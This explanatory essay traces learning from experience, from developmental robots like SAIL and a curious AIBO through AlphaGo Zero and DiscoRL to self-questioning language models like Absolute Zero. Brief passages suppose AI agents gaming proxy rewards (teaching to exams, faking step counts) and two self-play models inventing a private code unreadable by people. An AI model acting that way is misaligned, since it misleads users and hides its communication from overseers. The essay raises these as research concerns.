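Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, express the difference from ordinary engineering in two short formulas. A human designer *H* normally builds a machine *A* for both an environment *E* and a task *T*:

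*A* = *H*(*E*, *T*)

A developmental robot at birth, or time 0, depends only on the environment:

*A*(0) = *H*(*E*)

Whoever teaches the robot chooses its tasks later. The designer cannot prepare a floor plan or a list of words, because nobody has decided yet whether the robot will find its way around a building or follow commands. After birth, people are not allowed to adjust the robot's program and can influence it only through its sensors and movements. Weng and Hwang point out in *From Neural Networks to the Brain* that a mother can teach her child without looking inside the child's brain.

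Weng and his co-authors thought that three older approaches could not produce an adult's combination of vision, speech and language. In the first, engineers program a robot directly for each job. In the second, they write a learning program for one task and feed it data that people have selected and edited, but learning then only adjusts numbers inside a structure that people chose, as in Michie's matchboxes. In the third, artificial evolution, they breed robots over many generations, mostly in simulation. The article doesn't argue against artificial evolution in detail, and Weng and Hwang later called it compatible with the developmental approach, since each generation still has to develop.

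Part of the evidence for a general developmental program came from experiments in which neuroscientists connected the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That part gradually organised itself much like a visual area, and the animals learned to do visual tasks with it. This suggests that the brain uses similar learning rules for different senses, but it doesn't show that the rules are simple. Nobody knew them well enough to copy them into a robot.

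Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000) asked for $70 million over five years in *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, a white paper for American funding agencies. They expected a new robot industry to serve mainly research institutions, amusement parks, public services and defence for its first 10 to 20 years. They thought a humanoid robot would eventually cost about as much as a car plus a good personal computer, and that the industry could be as large as the car and computer industries combined. They also suggested measuring a robot's mental age with tests adapted from those psychologists use for infants and children.

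### What SAIL learned in the corridors

Weng's laboratory at Michigan State University had been working since 1996 on a robot called SAIL, short for Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner. It was the size of a person and had a wheelchair base, an arm with six joints, two cameras, a microphone and touch sensors.

About ten times a second, SAIL's program took in what the robot sensed and what it had just done, searched its memory for a similar situation and produced the action linked to it. The memory was a tree whose branches divided past situations into finer and finer groups, so the program had to compare a new image with only a few stored ones. The program identified which differences between images mattered for the action and ignored the rest, such as posters on a wall. Each experience updated the memory immediately, while the robot kept moving.

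A person taught SAIL to navigate by walking it through the university's Engineering Building, steering it by pushing pressure sensors at its shoulders. After four trips the person began to let go, and after about ten the robot could follow the corridors using only its cameras. Weng and Hwang report that one trip was usually enough for a straight section, while a corner took about ten. SAIL still made occasional mistakes at five places where daylight from tall windows was too bright for its cameras.

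SAIL learned spoken commands in a similar way. The teacher said a command and pressed the sensor that produced the right movement, and later used "good" and "bad" buttons to reward or discourage what the robot did on its own. After 15 to 30 minutes with one person, SAIL carried out about 90% of that person's commands correctly. The teacher could then use the commands to teach other behaviour without touching the robot. This was a small example of bootstrapping, and close to Turing's plan to begin with rewards and continue in language. *Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, 2003) describes another example, in which SAIL learned to draw single petals and then combined them into a flower in response to one command.

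People supplied more than the learning rule, though. SAIL had built-in reflexes, and before its "birth" its programmers trained the one that turned its eyes towards movement. To teach SAIL to look at a toy, the teacher used touch sensors to turn its eyes until the toy was in the centre of view. Weng and Hwang remark that this made the robot learn faster, and that nobody can do it with a baby.

Over repeated lessons with toys, SAIL's memory tree grew quickly and then stopped growing. The program added to the tree only when the teacher imposed an action clearly different from the one the robot would have chosen. Once the robot did what the teacher wanted, repetition refined what it knew but added little. Further progress depended on a person thinking of the next lesson.

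Weng and Hwang thought that the robot would have to "live" longer to learn a wider range of skills. They estimated that an adult brain can store 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and expected hard disks of that size to cost about $6,000 by 2008. One of their tests used 10 megabytes of memory. By a rough calculation that they called "not very realistic", a computer only twice as fast could search a memory ten million times as large in the same time, because the memory is organized as a tree, which gets deeper very slowly as it grows.

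But the robot would also have to fill that memory. SAIL's program received 2,400 pixels from the two cameras ten times a second. At one byte per pixel, the cameras would take about 130 years to deliver 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, even if the program kept every image.

### Artificial curiosity

A robot that chooses what to learn needs a way to decide what is worth the time. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes an attempt to give a robot this ability through a form of curiosity. The robot predicts what its sensors will register after an action, carries out the action and measures the error in its prediction.

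Some earlier researchers rewarded robots for large prediction errors so that the robots would look for surprises. Such a robot can get stuck on something it can never predict. For example, it might run into a wall again and again because it bounces off differently each time.

Oudeyer and colleagues reward a fall in the error instead:

learning progress = average error 15 attempts ago − average error now

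Each average covers about 25 attempts. Suppose the robot's prediction error stays at 0.5 when it runs into the wall and near 0 when it looks at a blank wall. Neither activity produces any progress. If its error with a rattle has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25, the progress is 0.15, so the robot chooses the rattle. Once it can predict the rattle as well as it ever will, progress falls to zero and the robot becomes more likely to choose another activity.

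This works only if the program compares errors within one kind of activity. Otherwise, a robot could switch from a hard activity with an error of 0.5 to an easy one with an error of 0.1 and collect a reward of 0.4 without learning anything. The robot isn't given a list of activities, so its program has to create one. It starts with all experiences in a single group and splits any group that becomes too large, choosing the division that best separates different outcomes. Each group has its own predictor and record of errors, which also keeps new lessons from overwriting old ones.

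The robot therefore does its own evaluation, and no teacher has to press a button. People still wrote the formula for that evaluation, and the robot cannot change it.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the system on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head, bash things with a leg, and crouch and bite, but it couldn't walk. Five numbers controlled these movements. Three on/off sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. The researchers put visual tags on the toys to make them easy to detect.

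The robot had to find out that one toy was good for biting and another for bashing, and that it would notice a toy swinging only if it was looking that way. It performed about one action a second, and a run lasted between several hours and nearly a day. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, its behaviour changed in this order:

1. It tried everything at random and rarely hit or bit a toy.
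2. It stopped biting and bashing and only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked around one toy, learning how the toy left and re-entered its view.
6. It repeatedly bit the toy that it could bite.
7. It repeatedly bashed the toy that it could set swinging.

Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded the robot for biting a toy. To find out how regular the pattern was, the researchers recorded several thousand actions, used them to train a simulation of the playground, and ran the curiosity-driven program in it 200 times. Every run reached a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% reached one of successful bashing. Only 34% followed the complete pattern, in which the robot started by looking, then bit and bashed aimlessly before doing either with the right toy.

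The researchers' choice of movements influenced the order. By their count, looking requires two numbers, biting three and bashing four, so the easiest thing to learn was also the simplest movement. They also made the world simple. Every toy came to rest before the next action, so nothing the robot did had lasting consequences. Three on-off sensors can produce only eight readings, and once a robot has learned to predict them as well as it can, it can make no further progress on that mat.

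In a related experiment, reported in *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) placed a curious robot among objects, only some of which could communicate. The robot eventually concentrated on vocal exchanges, although its designers had not given it a specific drive to communicate.

### A child-sized robot and its first words

Many laboratories later used the same robot, the iCub, for this kind of research. A European project began developing it in 2004. It is about a metre tall and has 53 motorised joints, and its designs and software are free for anyone to use.

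In *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*, from 2012, Caroline Lyon, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Joe Saunders asked 34 people to talk to an iCub robot as if it were a small child and teach it the names of shapes and colours. The robot began by babbling random syllables. Its program counted the syllables in the person's speech and made the robot more likely to babble the frequent ones. When the person approved of a word, the program made that word more likely too. The robot usually produced some recognisable words after a few minutes of conversation.

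The researchers compare this with the change from babbling to first words in children between about 6 and 14 months. The robot was much faster because it could already pronounce syllables and started with a speech recogniser that turned sound into phonemes, the basic units of speech. It also learned only the sounds of words, not their meanings.

### Why no robot grew up

Oudeyer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that no robot could yet learn throughout its life in the open-ended way that every human does. In 2013, Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan still called open-ended learning in the real world a major challenge for the field (*Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints*).

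One reason is that physical robots gather experience slowly. At the Playground robot's pace, collecting three million experiences would take about 34 days without a break and produce only around 230 megabytes of data. Running all 200 trials on the real robot, at nearly a day each, would have taken more than half a year. An extra robot, unlike an extra copy of a program, also wears out and needs someone to look after it.

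More capable bodies make the shortage of experience worse. If a robot tries ten settings for each of five parameters, it has 10<sup>5</sup> combinations to test, which takes about 28 hours at one per second. With ten settings for each of the iCub's 53 joints, there are 10<sup>53</sup> combinations. A curious robot still faces this problem, because it has to try an activity several times before it can tell whether it is making progress.

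Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan therefore argue that curiosity has to work with other constraints, such as ready-made movements, a body whose abilities become available gradually, and guidance from people. Children have all of these, but in a robot somebody has to design the first two and provide the third, so each one reduces what the robot develops for itself.

The learning rules were also weak. SAIL and the Playground robot depended on finding a similar experience in memory. This method can learn from very few examples, but it is of little help in unfamiliar situations. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge that dividing memory into separate groups makes it hard to generalise across them. They also left open how a robot could form goals, or combine small skills into larger ones without people designing the levels in advance. Their program looked only one action ahead, so it could not choose dull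 practice that would lead to a more interesting activity later. Weng also wrote in 2003 that high-level reasoning was still to come.

These problems together explain why development levelled off. Each robot learned what its sensors, movements and surroundings allowed, and then people had to provide a new lesson or a new robot. Another twenty years in the same corridors would have made SAIL more practised at following them but given it little new to learn.

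### Robots as models of children

The field has always had aims besides building an adult mind. The *Science* article also called for research on how children and animals develop, and Oudeyer (2010), in *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences*, argues that building a robot forces scientists to make a theory precise enough to test. In his example from insect research, robots that steered by simple reflexes, using the apparent movement of their surroundings, could travel down the middle of a corridor much as bees do. But they had trouble near unpatterned surfaces until researchers added a short-term memory, so reflexes alone could not account for how well bees navigate.

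The Playground Experiment led to a similar proposal about infants, who pay most attention to their own movements at one to two months, to people at two to four months and to objects from about five months. A drive for learning progress could produce these shifts without an inborn timetable, because each focus of attention in turn becomes too predictable to be interesting. Oudeyer and colleagues present this as speculation and stress that their robot is not a model of human development, which probably involves many other drives.

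This is a good defence of the research, since a robot that fails can still rule out a theory. But ruling out theories is a much smaller achievement than the industry the white paper predicted. Oudeyer also concedes that scientists who study behaviour are far from accepting robots as a standard tool. The field's main journal, *IEEE Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development*, changed its name in 2016 to *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*.

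### Starting from a pretrained model

By 2025, the best-known projects in robot learning used a large neural network already trained on images and text, and no longer started from scratch as a newborn would. Developers then trained the network on recordings of robots at work, mostly remotely controlled by people, until it could turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements.

The American company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, a model from 2024. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day is awake for that long in about two years and three months. In November 2025, another company, Generalist AI, reported training a model on 270,000 hours, or about 62 years at 12 hours a day. Many robots and operators can collect this experience at the same time, so it accumulates faster than it could with a single body.

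Recent robots have done a much wider range of tasks than SAIL did. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model controlling robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model could learn some short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. Both results come from the companies' own tests, and neither system is as generally competent in a kitchen as an adult.

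Under the 2001 definition, most of this training replaces development. People choose the tasks, record the examples and train the network before the robot starts work, which is close to the "spoon-fed" learning that Weng and his co-authors rejected. But the resulting model is less tied to particular tasks than their robots were, and pretraining could give it some of what a child gets from evolution and from watching during the first months of life.

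Practice after pretraining is closer to what they had in mind. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, which improves through its own attempts at a task and through human corrections. The company reported that this practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. People still decided what counted as success and chose the tasks, whereas a child on a play mat chooses its own, as the AIBO did.

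## Programs that learned from nothing but their own play

Board games avoid most of the problems that held the robots back. The pieces never wear out, a computer can play thousands of games at once, and the rules determine who won. In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go entirely through games against itself, without using any human games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. An earlier version of the program, AlphaGo Lee, had learned to imitate human experts before it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

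Self-play was an old idea by then. Michie's noughts-and-crosses program used it in the 1960s, and a backgammon program used it to reach master level in the 1990s. Go had been much harder. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues mention two earlier self-play programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that only reached weak amateur level.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

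AlphaGo Zero improves by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network takes the current position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so at first both are useless.
2. A search program uses these guesses to look ahead. It runs 1,600 trials of possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and chooses a move.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
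4. A training program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result. Later games use the adjusted network.

The search has to divide its trials between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. In each position it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

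Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, and *P* is the network's probability for the move. The search has tried this move *n* times and all the moves in the position *N* times in total. The constant *c* determines how readily the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 100 trials. Move A has a probability of 60%, 80 tries and an average evaluation of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.62. Move B has a probability of 10%, four tries and an average of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.70. The next trial therefore explores B. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

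The number of tries then becomes a lesson for the network. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search spent 800 of its 1,600 trials on it, training pushes the network's figure towards 50%. Training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + a small penalty for large weights

The first term measures how far the network's estimate *v* is from the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities *p* match the search's probabilities *π*.

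The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Once the network has learned to produce those moves without searching, the next search starts from a better guess. The network also has to learn from the results of finished games, because if it learned only to match its own search, it could be consistently wrong.

AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard against getting worse. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it. The best network then produced the next 25,000 games.

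### Three days or 1,700 years

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner and greedily captured stones. After 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match and won 100 games to 0. A second version with a larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

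AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about "ladders", sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but the program learned them only late in its training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

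*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) describes a more general version, AlphaZero, which was applied to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours of training. Once trained, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

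To convert the games into human playing time, suppose a person plays eight one-hour games a day, every day of the year. That comes to 2,920 games a year.

| Program and game | Milestone | Wall-clock time | Games | Human playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | Beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 3 days | 4.9 million | About 1,700 years |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, Go | Beats AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 40 days | 29 million | About 9,900 years |
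| AlphaZero, chess | Overtakes Stockfish | 4 hours | About 19 million | About 6,500 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Overtakes Elmo, a champion program | Under 2 hours | About 3.8 million | About 1,300 years |
| AlphaZero, Go | Overtakes AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | About 5 million | About 1,700 years |

The game counts for AlphaZero are estimates that assume it played at a steady rate throughout training. In chess, for instance, it overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, and it played 44 million games in all.

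Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the program accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days. The elapsed time was indeed a few days, but at a human pace the program's games would have taken well over a thousand years. Someone who played three games a day for 30 years would finish about 33,000 games, so AlphaGo Zero needed roughly 150 such careers' worth of games to beat AlphaGo Lee. It learned much less from each game than a person does and made up for this by playing far more of them.

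DeepMind achieved these short times by using a lot of hardware. If a Go game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero took 80 seconds to play one, and its 4.9 million games would have taken over 12 years if played one after another. To finish in three days, it must have played about 1,500 at a time. Meanwhile, 64 graphics processors trained the network. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to play its games and 64 newer ones for training. It passed Stockfish after four hours, but a single chip would have needed 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months, to play the same games.

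These times also leave out the research. The team had already spent years building earlier versions of AlphaGo, and it used a preliminary training run to help choose settings for AlphaGo Zero's search.

### What the designers supplied

DeepMind's results show that a program can exceed human experts in a difficult game without copying them. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that reinforcement learning can "perform much better" than systems relying on human expertise. But DeepMind's researchers still supplied several things that most real-life situations lack.

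| What people supplied | In Go or chess | In most of life |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The exact result of every legal move | Nobody can list everything that an action might cause |
| Evaluator | The winner of each finished game | Success is often delayed, partial or disputed |
| Simulator | Thousands of games at once | Plants, patients and customers react at their own speed |
| Architecture | A network whose input matches the grid of the board | Useful information comes in no fixed format |
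| Learning rule | A search and training procedure | Evolution gave children theirs, and scientists understand it only partly |

The program used the rules to determine which moves it could make, to calculate what would happen next during its search, and to score finished games. In 2019 DeepMind showed with a program called MuZero that the search does not always need to be given the rules. MuZero learned its own model of what would happen next and used it to plan in Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. But it still practised on real copies of the games, which enforced the rules and provided the scores.

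A perfect evaluator saves a huge amount of work. If a person had spent one minute judging each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, the judging would have taken more than nine years without a break. Someone learning to run a restaurant gets far less information. A good month might reflect better cooking, a nearby festival or a competitor's broken oven, and they can't repeat the same month with a different menu to find out.

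Self-play also provided an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little, while AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved at the same rate it did. Silver and colleagues point out that their method applies most directly to games in which both players see the whole position and one player's gain is the other's loss. Conversation poses a different problem, because two copies of a program practising it together could agree on a private code that no person understands.

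Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its architecture and search. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The researchers trained the new network and the kind used in AlphaGo Lee on the same set of games to compare them. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and predicting moves and winners with one network instead of two added about 600 more. Without search, the fully trained network was rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. With search, the program was rated 5,185. It discovered its knowledge of Go by itself, but to discover so much it needed a better learning system, which people had designed.

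DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the chess copy could not play shogi, no matter how much chess it played.

### Letting a search find the learning rule

A program that worked out its own learning rule would need less from its designers. Learning such rules is one part of Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms. Clune argues that either these algorithms or designing AI by hand could produce general AI first, and that both are worth pursuing. He urges the field to treat AI-generating algorithms as a "grand challenge" even if they turn out to be slower, because they would help explain how a simple process can produce intelligence.

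*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an attempt to evolve learning programs from nothing. Each candidate is a short program made of basic mathematical operations, with separate parts for setting up its memory, making a prediction and learning from the answer. The search starts with empty programs, changes them at random, tests them on small tasks, and repeats the process with the best ones.

Most random programs do nothing useful, and if each line could take 1,000 forms, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> ten-line programs. Evolution nevertheless found working neural networks that learned by gradient descent, the standard training method. In this test, other neural networks with random weights supplied the correct answers. The researchers then used small image-sorting tasks and allowed a wider choice of operations, to make the search less biased towards methods people already knew.

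In a third test, evolution started with an existing learning program and adapted it. When the task made it easy to memorise examples instead of learning a general pattern, evolution produced something like dropout, a method that prevents memorising by randomly ignoring some signals during training. When the task required fast learning, it produced programs that made large changes at first and smaller ones later.

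Researchers had already invented all of these methods, so the experiment mainly shows that a search can find good learning rules without being given a description of them, not that it would keep finding better ones. People chose the basic operations, the three-part form of the programs, the tasks and the selection procedure. The tasks were also far simpler than learning to play Go.

### Learning rules discovered from video games

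At DeepMind, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether an automatic search could replace even reinforcement learning's basic concepts, such as a prediction of future reward. Their method learned a training rule from simple tasks, including small grid worlds, and the rule could then train programs to play Atari games.

A much larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Normally, a programmer writes an equation that determines how a game-playing program (an "agent") should change its weights after receiving a reward. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the equation with a second neural network, called the meta-network. It starts with random weights, so the first learning rule is random too. The researchers then improve it in a loop:

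1. They create many agents and give each one its own copy of a game.
2. All the agents learn for a while, using the current meta-network as their learning rule.
3. A program measures how well the agents perform and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected this.
4. The program changes the meta-network in the direction that makes agents learn better, and the loop starts again.

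The agents also make some predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning. The meta-network determines what these predictions are about and how they are used. The researchers examined them afterwards and found that some concerned upcoming large rewards, and others concerned how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

The computation is demanding because step 3 has to trace the effect of a small change through everything the agents learned in step 2. The team ran hundreds of agents in parallel and used several techniques to reduce memory use.

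It discovered its first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), agents trained with Disco57 had an interquartile mean score of 13.86 on those games, higher than with any earlier human-designed rule. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, and researchers usually scale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Disco57 also worked on games that were not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, came from 103 games and other environments and did even better.

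Training on more varied games therefore produced a better rule. Oh and colleagues also found that the rule could train agents with much larger networks than those used to discover it. This is stronger evidence for Clune's approach than AutoML-Zero, because the search found a rule that beat experts' rules on a test the experts had worked on for years.

The meta-network corresponds to the learning rule that evolution produced in the natural precedents, and each new agent's training corresponds to a childhood. An agent starting an unfamiliar game inherits a good way to learn but no knowledge of the game.

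People still designed the games and their scores, the general layout of both networks, and the procedure that improves the meta-network. That procedure is itself a learning rule, so the system still depends on one that people wrote. DeepMind also ended the discovery process before using the discovered rule on new games, so an agent can't improve its own learning rule while it plays them.

It is also unclear whether this is the best way to search. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say there had been a "severe lack of comparison" between methods for discovering such rules.

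Several projects in 2026 tried to extend the approach. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaced the games that people designed with 16 environments generated by neural networks with random weights, and used these to discover a learning rule. This is close to the automatic creation of environments that Clune proposed, but Gaspard selected the 16 environments, ran the discovery process only once, and presents it as a proof of concept. It is unknown whether longer training would make the rule competitive with Disco103.

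Learning alongside others is difficult in a different way. Disco103 learned from agents that played alone, in games whose rules stayed the same. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies an agent that uses Disco103 and has to cooperate with a teammate that is also learning. Each keeps changing its behaviour in response to the other, as a child and a parent do.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for better optimisers, programs that look for the best solution to a mathematical problem. One language-model agent edits the optimiser's code, while another edits the first agent's instructions and its own. The researchers started from a deliberately simple design and allowed 100 rounds of editing.

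They report results of 121.7%, 114.7% and 104.3% relative to the best human-designed methods on three kinds of problem, and call these performance leaps. If the figures are ratios, the improvements are about 22%, 15% and 4%. According to the paper's subtitle, the optimiser evolved "from zero", but that applies only to the starting design. The language model had already learned from human text, which AutoML-Zero's random changes could not draw on.

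### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that AI in general should now learn as AlphaZero did. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that language models can do far more kinds of things than game-playing programs. But they argue that a system that imitates people is unlikely to go far beyond them, and that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model.

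Their alternative is data that improves along with the learner, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. They expect future systems to differ from language models in four ways. These systems would learn continuously for years instead of starting over in each conversation. They would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through text. Their rewards would come from the results of their actions, and they could develop ways of reasoning that do not copy human thought.

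Silver and Sutton distinguish rewards based on results from rewards based on "human prejudgement", where a person rates an action without seeing its result. If an expert scores cake recipes that nobody has baked, a system can't discover a good cake that the expert would have rejected, but it can if people eat the cakes and report whether they liked them. Human opinions can therefore still serve as rewards, as long as they are about the result.

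To support this, they imagine an AI trained entirely on what people thought 5,000 years ago. It might explain physical events by the spirits in things, and however well it reasoned, it could not arrive at modern physics without experiments. This is a good argument that new knowledge requires contact with the world, but a weaker one against language models, since a model that starts from existing science can suggest experiments for people to carry out.

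The essay continues Sutton's 2019 argument, which he called the "bitter lesson". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it as the view that the biggest advances in AI have come from methods that use a lot of computation and little built-in human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton's best recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that performed at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by practising with a proof-checking program. However, the human proofs gave it a start that AlphaGo Zero did not have, and a proof checker is almost as reliable an evaluator as the rules of Go. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that practice can take a system beyond the human examples it started with, but it provides little evidence about subjects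 where no program can check the answer.

### Where the rewards would come from

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that self-play never moved from simulated games to the real world, where problems have no fixed end and goals are hard to define. They suggest using a neural network to combine things people already measure, such as exam results, heart rates, profits and energy consumption, into a reward that suits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fit, for example, it might use their heart rate, sleep and number of steps.

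Such measurements are easier to manipulate than the result of a Go game. A system rewarded for exam results might teach a student to pass exams without learning much Spanish, and one rewarded for step counts might encourage a user to shake their phone instead of walking. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's satisfaction correct the reward over time, much as people revise a target when someone finds a way to cheat. They admit that this can't guarantee a perfect match with what people want. It also works only if the user notices the problem, which could take years if the harm is slow.

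Even with good rewards, these systems would have to wait for real events, as children do. Silver and Sutton cite drug trials as an example and see the delay as a possible safety benefit, because it could slow AI that improves itself. They also recognise that people would have fewer chances to intervene in systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, and that reasoning unlike a human's would be harder to understand.

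In *Entry #3*, Sans objects that Silver and Sutton's essay dismisses serious technical problems and uses speculative language that could mislead people about progress in AI. This is a fair criticism of their claim that current technology, with suitable algorithms, already provides a "sufficiently powerful foundation", because their examples of success come from games, mathematics and computer tasks. The advisers, teachers and scientists they describe, which would learn for years, are proposals.

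Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience*, a blog post from March 2026, says the company reportedly raised around $1 billion in its first funding round, the largest ever for a European start-up. The investment shows that some investors take the idea seriously, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding reliable rewards. Other developers have avoided much of that problem by starting with a language model and having it practise mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

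## Language models that set their own exercises

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. This doesn't require written solutions, but someone has to supply the problems, and they must get harder as the model improves.

In 2025 some research groups had models write the problems too. The same model acts as a setter, which invents a problem, and as a solver, which attempts it several times. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, and the setter earns one for problems of useful difficulty. The setter is supposed to write harder problems as the solver improves, much as AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength.

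### Exercises made of small programs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a system around short programs in the language Python. Each exercise has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so that an input of 5 gives 13. There are three kinds of exercise:

- Deduction: given the program and the input 5, predict the output, 13.
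- Abduction: given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given a few pairs, such as 5 and 13 or 1 and 5, and a short description, write a program that also gets some hidden pairs right.

The Python interpreter, which runs Python code, acts as the evaluator. For deduction and abduction, the setter writes only a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output, so the setter can pose a question without knowing the answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. The interpreter also marks the solver's answers, and in abduction it accepts any input that produces the right output.

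Zhao and colleagues started with one trivial program, which returns its input, and say that the model could have started without it. After that, the setter's prompt contains a few of its earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different. Training then adjusts one set of weights using the rewards from both roles.

### What makes an exercise useful

Ideally, the setter's reward would measure how much the solver learns from an exercise, but measuring that directly would take a separate training run for each exercise. The share of the solver's attempts that succeed is a substitute that takes less computation to measure.

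Suppose the solver tries an exercise ten times. Training compares the attempts and makes the better ones more likely. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. With nine right and one wrong, there are 9 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With five of each, there are 25, the most possible, so the solver learns most from an exercise it gets right half the time.

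R-Zero, a second system from 2025, rewards its setter in line with this reasoning. If *p* is the share of answers that count as correct, the reward is 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|, before a deduction for repetitive questions. In Absolute Zero, the reward is 1 − *p*, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Pairs of a right and a wrong answer | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
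|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero therefore gives the setter the highest reward for exercises that the solver rarely gets right. But the setter gets no reward if the solver fails all ten times, which happens about 35% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, so the setter's average reward is highest when the solver's chance of success is about 23% per attempt.

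### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems that people had written. Most of the starting models came from Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. "Coder" versions have extra training on computer code, and the number before the B in a model's name gives its size in billions of weights.

| Starting model | Coding score | Mathematics score | Overall |
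|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
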